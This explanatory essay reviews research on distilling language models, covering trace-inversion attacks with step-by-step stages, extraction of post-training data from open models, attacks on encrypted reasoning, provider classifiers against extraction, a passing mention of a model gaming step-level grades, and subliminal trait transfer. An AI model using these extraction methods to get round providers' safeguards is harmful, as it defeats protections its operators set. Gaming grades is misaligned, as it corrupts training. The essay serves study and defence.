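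Results from smaller students fit this explanation. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), Qwen2.5 models trained on the same 1,000 questions scored 6.7% on AIME with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, 10% with 7 billion and 36.7% with 32 billion. (The last figure is well below the 50% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured, another sign of how noisy this test is.) However, DeepSeek's 1.5B student reached 28.9% with 800 times as many examples, so activation can't fully explain the results. A large set of examples can apparently also teach a small model new skills.

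The targets were also narrower, since mathematics and programming test a fairly specific skill, while the broad imitators of 2023 had to match ChatGPT's factual knowledge. A few thousand conversations can teach a model how to set out an answer, but they can't contain most of the facts people might ask about.

The third change was that teachers supplied their reasoning as well as their answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested the effect of this by training Llama-3.2-3B on outputs from three commercial models. On grade-school mathematics problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 51.75% and 54.78% after training on the teachers' reasoning traces. The traces helped much less on harder problems, where the student scored between 12.09% and 16.33% with them and 11.25% with answers alone. The starting score below 1%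 suggests that the student often failed to answer in the expected format, so some of its gain on the grade-school problems may come from learning that format.

Nobody has repeated the 2023 experiments changing one of these things at a time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Further training on a teacher's outputs can make a capable student worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for comparing students only after distillation, without checking whether distillation had improved them. In one example from *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026), training on answers alone lowered a 7B Qwen model's score on MATH-500 from 71.2% to 61.0%.

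By 2025, some student models nearly matched leading models on the skill they were trained on. *DeepDistill* (2025) reports that a 72B model scored 79.2% on AIME after fine-tuning alone, compared with 79.8% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, the 72B model scored 65.7%, almost six points behind R1.

### Agents and tool use

An agent's training example is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the commands the agent issued, the computer's output and any reasoning the agent wrote in between. Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers, on the same tasks, and trained Qwen3-32B separately on each set. They tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks carried out by typing commands.

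| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% |

The student learned most from the weakest agent and least from the strongest, as did a student with 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Claude going almost straight to the solution, while DeepSeek's model kept looking at files before changing them. In DeepSeek's trajectories, 13.4% of the commands that changed something followed a look at the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5% in Claude's. When the researchers excluded such inspection steps from the loss, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%, whereas excluding the same number of random steps lowered it only to 19.1%.

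The best student beat the worst by the equivalent of about five tasks out of 89, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. The design also put Claude at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues used only tasks that all four teachers had solved. The data therefore contained no examples of Claude succeeding where the others failed, and those are the examples where a stronger teacher should have the most to offer.

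Training on a small dataset of 15,300 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score to 24.3%, about seven times what it had been, but still far below every teacher's.

Larger datasets have produced more capable students. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes over 200,000 trajectories of programming work by two openly available models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. A student trained on them fixed 61.7% of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of those in the harder SWE-bench Pro. A recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) uses about 430,000 trajectories, mostly from GLM-5.2, and adds web search, customer conversations with tool use, and office work to the programming tasks. Recorded text can therefore teach a good deal of agent skill, but these datasets are weaker evidence about closed models because their developers hide the reasoning between the commands.

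### What the answers leave behind

An outsider with even a million of R1's answers would not have the data and tools for producing the next improvement. DeepSeek's account of R1 lists much of what a developer normally keeps: 66,000 preference pairs, 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, two reward models trained on these collections, and programs that checked mathematical answers and ran code against tests.

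Graders and training tasks can take a model beyond any available teacher. DeepSeek trained its base model by reinforcement learning with no examples of reasoning to copy, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Gudibande and colleagues point out that imitation can take a student only about as far as its teacher. To go further, the student's owner has to build graders and tasks, perhaps with a commercial model's help, or wait for a better teacher.

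Failed experiments don't show up in the answers either. DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning gave no meaningful gains on two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. It also tried grading each step of a solution separately, but had trouble defining the steps and preventing the model from gaming the grades. DeepSeek published these failures, but a developer that keeps its failures private leaves rivals to repeat them, even if those rivals have copied the finished model's behaviour well.

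The student also doesn't learn any behaviour that the prompts didn't elicit from its teacher. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained to imitate ChatGPT became less toxic because ChatGPT's everyday conversations included refusals. Someone who collects only programming answers would get few refusals, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that models distilled for coding may learn little or none of their teacher's safety training.

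### Recovering post-training data from open models

Post-training data is a partial exception, at least when the model's weights are public. During post-training, chat models learn special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. The model wrote a user's question and an answer, often very close to an example from its post-training data.

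They did this a million times with OLMo 2 13B, whose developer has published all its training data. When they compared the results with that data letter by letter, they found almost no copies, because small changes, such as different numbers in a multiple-choice list, prevented a match. Comparing by meaning, they found at least ten times as many. The model reproduced some training examples much more closely than others.

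The researchers then collected about 930,000 extracted examples, roughly as many as in the original fine-tuning set, and used them to fine-tune the smaller OLMo 2 7B. The resulting model scored 78.5% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 73.8% for a model trained on the original data. It scored lower on harder mathematics (17.1% against 20.8%) and on following precise instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). These results do not prove that the researchers had recovered the original examples, since ordinary distillation on new text from the same model might work about as well.

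They also recovered questions used in reinforcement learning, some word for word. This surprised them because reinforcement learning rewards good answers and doesn't directly teach the model to repeat the questions. A Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning on 57,000 extracted questions achieved most of the performance of one trained on the originals. So a model's output can contain some of the tasks its developer used, though not the reward models that graded general answers.

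The method doesn't work directly on closed models, because the provider's software inserts the markers and a customer cannot send one alone. Barbero and colleagues say an attacker would have to imitate the markers' effect with ordinary text, which they consider harder but not necessarily impossible.

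## Hidden reasoning: between exposed and protected

Customers pay for every token of a reasoning trace, so the trace is in one sense part of the product. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes it as the model's internal record for working through a task, and OpenAI protects the trace much as it protects the weights.

Traces are worth guarding because a student can learn far more from them than from answers alone, as the small Llama student did with grade-school mathematics. A trace usually has many more tokens than an answer; R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens on the questions Zhang and colleagues used. A trace also shows how to choose the next step, which the student will have to do alone on a new problem. Traces can also contain a company's hidden instructions, its safety rules or a customer's private information.

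Customers instead see much shorter summaries. GPT-5.4 mini's had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter the length of the traces.

Many interfaces also return the full trace in encrypted form. The customer's software stores the encrypted block and sends it back with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider having to keep a copy. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered readable reasoning from the encrypted blocks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

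### Writing a trace from the answer

A rival who cannot get the real traces can try to write substitutes. Explaining how someone might have reached a known answer is easier than finding the answer, so a fairly weak model may be able to write plausible reasoning for a much stronger model's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, which they call an inversion model.

The attacker needs an open reasoning model whose traces are visible. In the most realistic experiments, this was the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, here called the weak model. The attack has three stages:

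1. The weak model answers 10,000 questions from a public collection of mathematics, science, programming and logic problems. Another model shortens each of its traces into a summary that imitates the victim's summaries in style and length. The inversion model, which starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learns to write the trace when given the rest. Its loss is −log p(trace | question, answer, summary).
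2. The attacker sends the victim a different 10,000 questions, collects its answers and summaries, and has the inversion model write a trace for each.
3. The student trains on the questions, each followed by the reconstructed trace and the victim's answer, with the ordinary token-by-token loss.

Only the second stage involves the victim. With GPT-5.4 mini as the victim, it cost $173.28.

In one example, GPT-5.4 mini had to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). It returned a short, correct derivation of k = −1/3, and its summary covered little more than the plan to compute both vectors, set up a proportion and solve it. From this the inversion model wrote a long monologue with steps that GPT-5.4 mini may never have taken: setting up the proportion, considering whether vectors pointing in opposite directions count, and looking for other solutions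 before settling on −1/3.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two student models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered competition problems from MATH-500, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from JEEBench.

| Training data | Llama on MATH-500 | Qwen on JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (the student as downloaded) | 42.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0 | 27.6 |
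| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| The weak model's own traces | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Reconstructed traces, inversion model trained on the weak model | 48.3 | 31.6 |
| R1's own traces | 59.6 | 43.7 |
| Reconstructed traces, inversion model trained on R1 | 52.4 | 43.7 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight that Llama reached 52.4% with reconstructed traces, compared with 16.4% with GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, and that Qwen reached 31.6%, compared with 19.7% with the weak model's own traces.

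Both comparisons make the method look stronger than it is. Training on summaries lowered Llama's score, so the method's gain is 36 points over the summary-trained model but only about 10 over the original. The 52.4% also required an inversion model trained on R1, and anyone with R1's traces could have trained Llama on them directly and reached 59.6%. Qwen's 31.6% is only 3.3 points above its score before training and just below the weak model's own 32.6%.

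R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these problems, so inversion had little to add. Zhang and colleagues expect inversion to help most when the victim is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can read. Their closest test of this treated R1 as the victim and gave the attacker only the weak model. Qwen started at 28.3% on JEEBench and reached 36.3% with the reconstructed traces, which was higher than the weak model's own score. It reached 43.7% with R1's real traces, so the reconstructions produced about half the gain of the real ones.

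With GPT-5.4 mini as the victim and an inversion model trained on R1, increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 raised Qwen's score from 67.0% to 80.8% on MATH-500 and from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench. Neither student's score rose above its starting level on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the reconstructed traces follow a style of reasoning suited to mathematics.

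### Useful without being accurate

R1's reasoning is public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare reconstructed traces with the real ones. The reconstructions made with the weak model and summaries were on average 81% as long as R1's traces and scored 52.8 F1 on overlap in individual tokens. An untrained Qwen model that was simply asked to write the reasoning scored 35.4, so a good part of the overlap comes from the texts being about the same problem. The reconstructions scored only 24.8 on a measure that also takes word order into account, so they are clearly different texts from the originals.

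Reconstructed traces can still be just as good for training as real ones. In one experiment, the inversion model had learned from R1's traces on other questions and saw only R1's answers, without summaries. Llama scored 62.0% on MATH-500 after training on the reconstructions and 59.6% after training on R1's real traces. That difference of 12 problems out of 500 is too small to show that reconstructions are better, but they were evidently no worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dead ends and backtracking in R1's real traces, whereas an inversion model that already has the answer writes a more direct route to it.

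A student model needs worked steps that lead to right answers, and most problems can be solved in more than one way. The reconstructions therefore don't have to match the victim's real reasoning to be useful, and for GPT-5.4 mini, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they resemble it. The attacker has used the victim's output to improve another model without obtaining the trace or learning anything certain about how the victim reasons. Keeping a trace secret therefore doesn't, by itself, keep a skill from spreading.

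A rival can even ask the target model itself to reconstruct the reasoning behind its responses, instead of using a separate inversion model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step.

### Students that do without the trace

Reconstructed traces only have to be a good enough starting point if the student's owner plans to continue training it with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* criticises earlier tests of defences for measuring the student immediately after distillation, as if its owner would stop training there. After further reinforcement learning, students trained on data easily obtained through current interfaces improved as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. The paper concludes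 that a defence probably fails if it reveals enough to reconstruct approximate traces.

When training an agent, a student may not need even an approximate reasoning trace, because the teacher's commands are visible and carry much of the skill. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, trained students on a teacher's actions and left the space for reasoning empty. Because this could have taught the student to stop reasoning, they added a second loss term that penalised drift from the student's original behaviour on text it had written itself. When they switched reasoning back on, the student reasoned in its own style but acted more like the teacher.

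With an open Qwen model of 27 billion parameters as the teacher, this raised the success rate of the small Qwen3-4B from 7% to 18% on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. Adding a short summary of the teacher's reasoning before each action raised it to 35%. Kopiczko and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on the visible outputs of a closed teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface returns. The student reached 48% on AppWorld and went from 3% to 28% on the software issues of SWE-bench Verified.

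Summaries made some of Zhang and colleagues' student models much worse, but helped these students a great deal. The two experiments used different tasks, students and training methods, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible. But the poor results from direct training on summaries clearly do not mean that summaries are useless to a student.

### What the exact traces still add

Anthropic and OpenAI have both trained student models on their own models' reasoning to measure how well hiding that reasoning protects it. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the teacher. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that a student trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 issues out of 500. It does not give the student's score before training, so it is unknown how much of the 71.8% came from the summaries.

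OpenAI's experiment, part of its November 2026 post *Combatting adversarial distillation*, was about cybersecurity. Two copies of one model learned from an Astra-class teacher's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy saw the summaries that customers see and the other saw the exact traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these scores, in per cent, for students allowed to reason at the greatest length tested:

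| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software, such as the code used in browsers. OpenAI concluded that skills learned from exact traces, even traces of permitted defensive work, carry over to other tasks, and that protecting the traces limits how much capability spreads.

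The student trained on exact traces scored higher in all four rows. But on SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning added 29 points to the score of the student trained on summaries, far more than the advantage from exact traces at either stage. The result also reversed on ExploitBench when the students had about 16,000 tokens for reasoning instead of about 520,000. The student trained on summaries then scored 18.0%, compared with 13.6% for the one trained on exact traces. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

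A bigger problem is that both companies compared exact traces with raw summaries. A capable rival would first expand the summaries into full traces, or use a method like Kopiczko and colleagues'. The gaps of 8 to 10 points therefore probably overstate how much hiding the traces hinders such a rival. It is unclear by how much, because Zhang and colleagues used small student models and fairly short problems. Reconstructing the reasoning behind hours of work on a large program may be much harder.

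### Guarding the real traces

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new measures have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. It describes several of these measures. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. A two-stage classifier looks for and blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic puts its false-positive rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate under 0.1%.

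OpenAI rebuilt its defences after a campaign that began in July 2026 and aimed to make its models reproduce their protected reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, the company trains its models to recognise and refuse such requests while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs, including the values a model passes to outside tools, which could leak reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. GPT-6.2 also ties its reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the later reasoning if someone changes an earlier message.

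OpenAI tested this with six attacking models that adjusted their methods to the target's responses and had only the information an outside user would have. These are the average success rates that 日本時事新聞 reports:

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, launch defences | GPT-6.2 Astra, new defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about earlier questions | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

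The model and the defences both changed between the two columns, so the test does not separate their effects. A low success rate also protects less than it appears to if attackers can keep trying. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 traces to teach a student model to reason. An attacker would need about 1,900 attempts to collect that many at a 54% success rate, and 500,000 at 0.2%, which a large company could afford if nobody stopped it. Charges, account bans and limits on repeated attempts are therefore as important as the classifiers.

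Both companies measured their own success. OpenAI's test covers only the attacks that its attacking models came up with, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it detects. Even so, the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is so large that copying real traces in bulk has very likely become much harder.

None of this stops trace inversion, which works from answers and summaries that the customer is supposed to see. Zhang and colleagues argue that altering the visible reasoning to make it less useful for training another model wouldn't stop it either, because the attacker can ignore that reasoning and work from the answer.

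### What hiding costs customers

A company that lets an agent work on its systems can use the reasoning trace to catch mistakes early. If the agent misunderstands an instruction, the trace may show this several steps before the agent deletes the wrong files. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) raises this objection to hiding traces on behalf of people who run agents. O'Shei concedes that a trace is not always reliable, but considers it often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a bad process runs longer before anyone notices. O'Shei also thinks customers should be able to see tokens they have paid for.

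A summary preserves some of this, but the customer cannot check whether the three quarters it left out included an important sentence. The provider can still monitor the full trace and could warn the customer, who would then have to trust the provider's judgement about what counts as a problem.

The safeguards also affect honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that Anthropic can block a legitimate request and charge for it even though the model gives no response. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a business sending a million legitimate requests would have about 1,000 of them blocked. The true rate is lower, though the errors may not be spread evenly among customers. A developer who often asks a model to explain its work is presumably more likely to trigger the classifier than someone translating menus. According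 to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's post gives no false-positive rate.

Developers of agents often edit a conversation as it grows. They replace old messages with a summary or shorten a tool's long output to save money and stay within the model's limits. With GPT-6.2, such edits make the later reasoning disappear, so the model has to think again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, and offers its own tool for compressing a conversation that keeps the reasoning intact afterwards.

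The providers answer that they are preventing a greater harm. Anthropic argues that companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match the models' abilities, and that people could use them to cause significant damage in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI argues similarly, and offers its experiment with the two students as evidence that the danger extends to traces of harmless work. Anthropic acknowledges that some developers have had to update their software and that its classifiers occasionally block legitimate requests. It also reports losing meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had used trillions of tokens. It says doing nothing would have been easier, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

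The lost revenue is some evidence that the companies take the threat seriously, though protecting their lead over competitors would also justify losing it. Their argument is strongest against people who collect millions of traces. It does not really answer O'Shei's complaint, which is about a customer who wants to read the reasoning of its own agents. Giving that customer access is difficult because the customer could save and train on any trace it can read. A company that insists on reading every step can run an open-weight model, but then it has to do without the strongest closed ones.

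## Does the boundary run between pre-training and post-training?

A rival can copy much of a model's reasoning skill from its answers, while nearly all of its pre-training corpus stays out of reach. It is tempting to conclude that post-training leaks and pre-training doesn't. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. An interface gives outsiders samples of a model's behaviour, not the files and data behind it.
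2. Post-training changes a narrow range of behaviour that ordinary answers display, so a modest sample is enough to teach it to another model.
3. Pre-training supplies breadth, which no affordable sample covers.
4. A rival already has a base model to build on.

Therefore an interface exposes post-training and protects pre-training.

The first premise has exceptions, such as the final matrix of two OpenAI models and the novels that Claude reproduced, but they are too small to affect the argument. The other three premises are less certain.

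### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The best-known evidence that post-training changes little comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

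Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but given 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both, so its pass@256 is about 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. Pass@1 rises to 30%, which makes the model far more useful, but pass@256 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

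Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. The researchers also read the base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems. Most of those problems had at least one solution with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

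If that is right, premise 2 looks strong, because a teacher's answers only have to show the student which of its existing lines of reasoning to use. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their 1,000 examples worked this way.

Several later papers report evidence against this. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during training. It attributes the fall in pass@256 to training for too long, which makes the model stop solving other problems. But a model with a 0.3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 46% of the time, so those failures don't prove that the base model was unable to solve the problems. The paper's second experiment is stronger evidence, because training only on the hardest group of problems raised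 pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also raised pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, but it gave them a teacher's guidance on problems at or beyond their limits, so distillation may explain some of the gain.

Studies of models' internal states don't settle the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features associated with reasoning that were undetectable early in reinforcement learning and clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training had changed models' outputs without reshaping how they represent arithmetic errors.

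*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step is correct, so the probabilities of getting each step right multiply. With a 90% chance of getting each step right, a model completes a 100-step solution about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. Reinforcement learning that improves per-step accuracy this much puts a whole class of long tasks within reach, even if it teaches the model no new kind of step. This effect would be hard to see in the tests by Yue and colleagues, which mostly used problems short enough for a base model to solve by luck.

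Yue and colleagues report another result that is a bigger problem for the argument. They tested DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter student alongside its base model, and the student's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Learning from R1's answers had widened the range of problems it could solve. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model can already do, the reasoning patterns the student picked up came largely from R1's pre-training and leaked through R1's answers. If reinforcement learning created those patterns, post-training is broader than premise 2 allows, and "narrow" is the wrong word for it.

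### What the computing pays for

Laboratories now treat post-training as a major part of building a model. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduces estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing. Pre-training's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, and 7% of a much larger total may still be more computing than before. Other accounts fit this trend. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains in capability to reinforcement learning, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) credits extra post-training computing with helping the model perform comparably to GPT-5.

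The growth in spending on post-training doesn't mean that it puts a great deal of information into the weights. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and a pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, however long the attempt took. Lambert shows a chart from Microsoft AI covering a million attempts from one day of training. If a program had graded each one as a pass or a fail, the grades would have contained at most 125 kilobytes. Graders that write comments or give detailed scores supply more information, but still very little for such an expensive process. A skill can be expensive to discover and still cheap to copy, so the growth in spending doesn't refute premise 2, though it does mean that the developer has more to lose.

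The word "modest" is less accurate now. In the Microsoft chart, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took seven minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Customers can see most of what an agent does in those turns, but a student model needs many such records, and separate ones for web research, office work and every other skill that developers now train.

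Anthropic has accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude between them. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that these would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, a fully open model, had about 20 billion. According to the article, this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are negligible.

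Interconnects also points out that another model's answers cannot replace reinforcement learning. The student model has to generate its own attempts, which accounts for most of the cost. A rival that wants to go beyond imitation therefore needs its own computing power, however many answers it has bought.

### Can a rival buy breadth?

Premise 3 depends on what counts as affordable. DeepSeek pre-trained its V3 base model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Buying that many from a commercial model at an assumed $10 per million would cost $148 million, and a tenth as many would cost about $15 million. A large company could pay either sum. The volume is also plausible, since Anthropic has reported that the distillers it turned away had used trillions of tokens. But a provider would probably notice a single customer buying that many.

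A trillion tokens still wouldn't contain every fact stored in the teacher model. If a certain small museum appears on average once in 10 trillion tokens of the teacher's unprompted output, a sample of one trillion has only about a 10% chance of including it. Each further trillion tokens would mostly repeat common knowledge already in the sample. The buyer could ask about the museum directly, but only after learning that it exists, and listing every such question would require a large collection of text.

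In practice, developers put a strong model to better use by having it improve text they already own. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a typical chain. A company buys a first batch of examples from a GPT model and uses them to train a small specialist, such as one that turns PDF files into clean text. The specialist processes an enormous number of documents, and the company then trains a new model from scratch on the result. The article raises the question of whether that last model counts as distilled from GPT. The model certainly benefited from GPT, which supplied the skill of reading the documents, but its facts came from the documents themselves.

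A teacher model that writes new textbooks or worked solutions passes on more of its own knowledge. This synthetic text has blurred the stages of training, because developers now add large amounts of it between ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning, in a phase called mid-training. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, discussed this in Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese report on the conversation, says Millidge claimed that synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state after reinforcement learning. This is a rough figure from conversation, but if it is even half right, one model's post-trained skills are going into the next model before its post-training begins, and a base model may already contain skills produced by another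 company's reinforcement learning.

On the same podcast, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, complained that open-weight models all write like Claude because so many developers distil it. Style is easy to copy, so the resemblance is only weak evidence about whether distillation also copies knowledge.

A base model can also be strong without added synthetic data. DeepSeek says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. Chatbots presumably wrote some of those pages. DeepSeek credits the mathematics and code in that text with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This suggests that a rival can get most of its model's breadth from the same public sources as the leaders. Its main disadvantage in pre-training is in selecting the text and paying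 for the computing.

So premise 3 holds for rare knowledge and is doubtful for the rest. It is hard to say how doubtful, because the evidence on synthetic text is mainly practitioners' descriptions rather than experiments that measure how much of a teacher model's knowledge reaches a new base model.

### The base model a rival starts from

The fourth premise was only half true in 2023, when Gudibande and colleagues had to build their imitation models on a much weaker base model than ChatGPT's, but it is truer now. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business, whereas hardly anyone had used R1 for paid work. However, these are finished models whose post-training may have drawn on Claude, so we can't tell from their scores how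 good their base models are.

A better base model lets a rival get more from post-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained many small models and measured the level at which further reinforcement learning stopped helping. Among models with 20 million parameters, that level rose with the amount of pre-training (a correlation of 0.73). Results from models this small are weak evidence about models 50,000 times larger, but Krishna and colleagues found a similar effect with distillation when they replaced BERT with a stronger starting model.

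The truer premise 4 becomes, the less it matters that premise 3 is true. If the best public base model were as good as the one inside GPT-6, keeping OpenAI's pre-training data secret would protect almost nothing. If the leading companies instead pull ahead in pre-training, imitators' models will reach a limit that training on more answers can't raise.

A rival without the means to pre-train also depends on others to keep publishing new base models. Millidge observed that continued training on one base eventually stops producing worthwhile gains, which is why developers return to pre-training.

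### Learning from numbers

Premise 2 assumes that a student learns what the answers display. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can learn a trait that the answers don't display, and they called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then trained a student on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the cat.

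The transfer worked when teacher and student shared the same underlying model, and largely failed otherwise. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a mathematical explanation that Cloud and colleagues offered. The teacher is the original model plus a small change. Training a student with the original weights to imitate the teacher, on any text at all, moves it towards the teacher's weights, so it also picks up other effects of the change, including the preference for cats. If the student starts from different weights, matching the same numbers has no particular connection with cats.

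Tang and colleagues tested which similarities matter. They ran thousands of trials, mostly on models with only 160 million parameters, and counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every student in a control group.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
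| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model greatly helps a student acquire its teacher's preference, but it isn't strictly necessary. Part of the signal is just how often the teacher used each number. When the researchers replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at those frequencies, students built on the same model still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference.

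Experiments with larger models mostly show the same gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

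Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular shortcut that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In their experiments, the preference disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually weakened or vanished when they changed the standard instructions before the question. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full training, though in a much smaller model.

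This slightly helps developers of closed models. Competitors don't have a closed model's base, so they are unlikely to absorb much from it through meaningless numbers. Keeping the pre-trained weights secret therefore also protects some of the post-training, an effect the four premises don't cover. Open-weight families lack this protection because anyone can train a student from the same base as the teacher.

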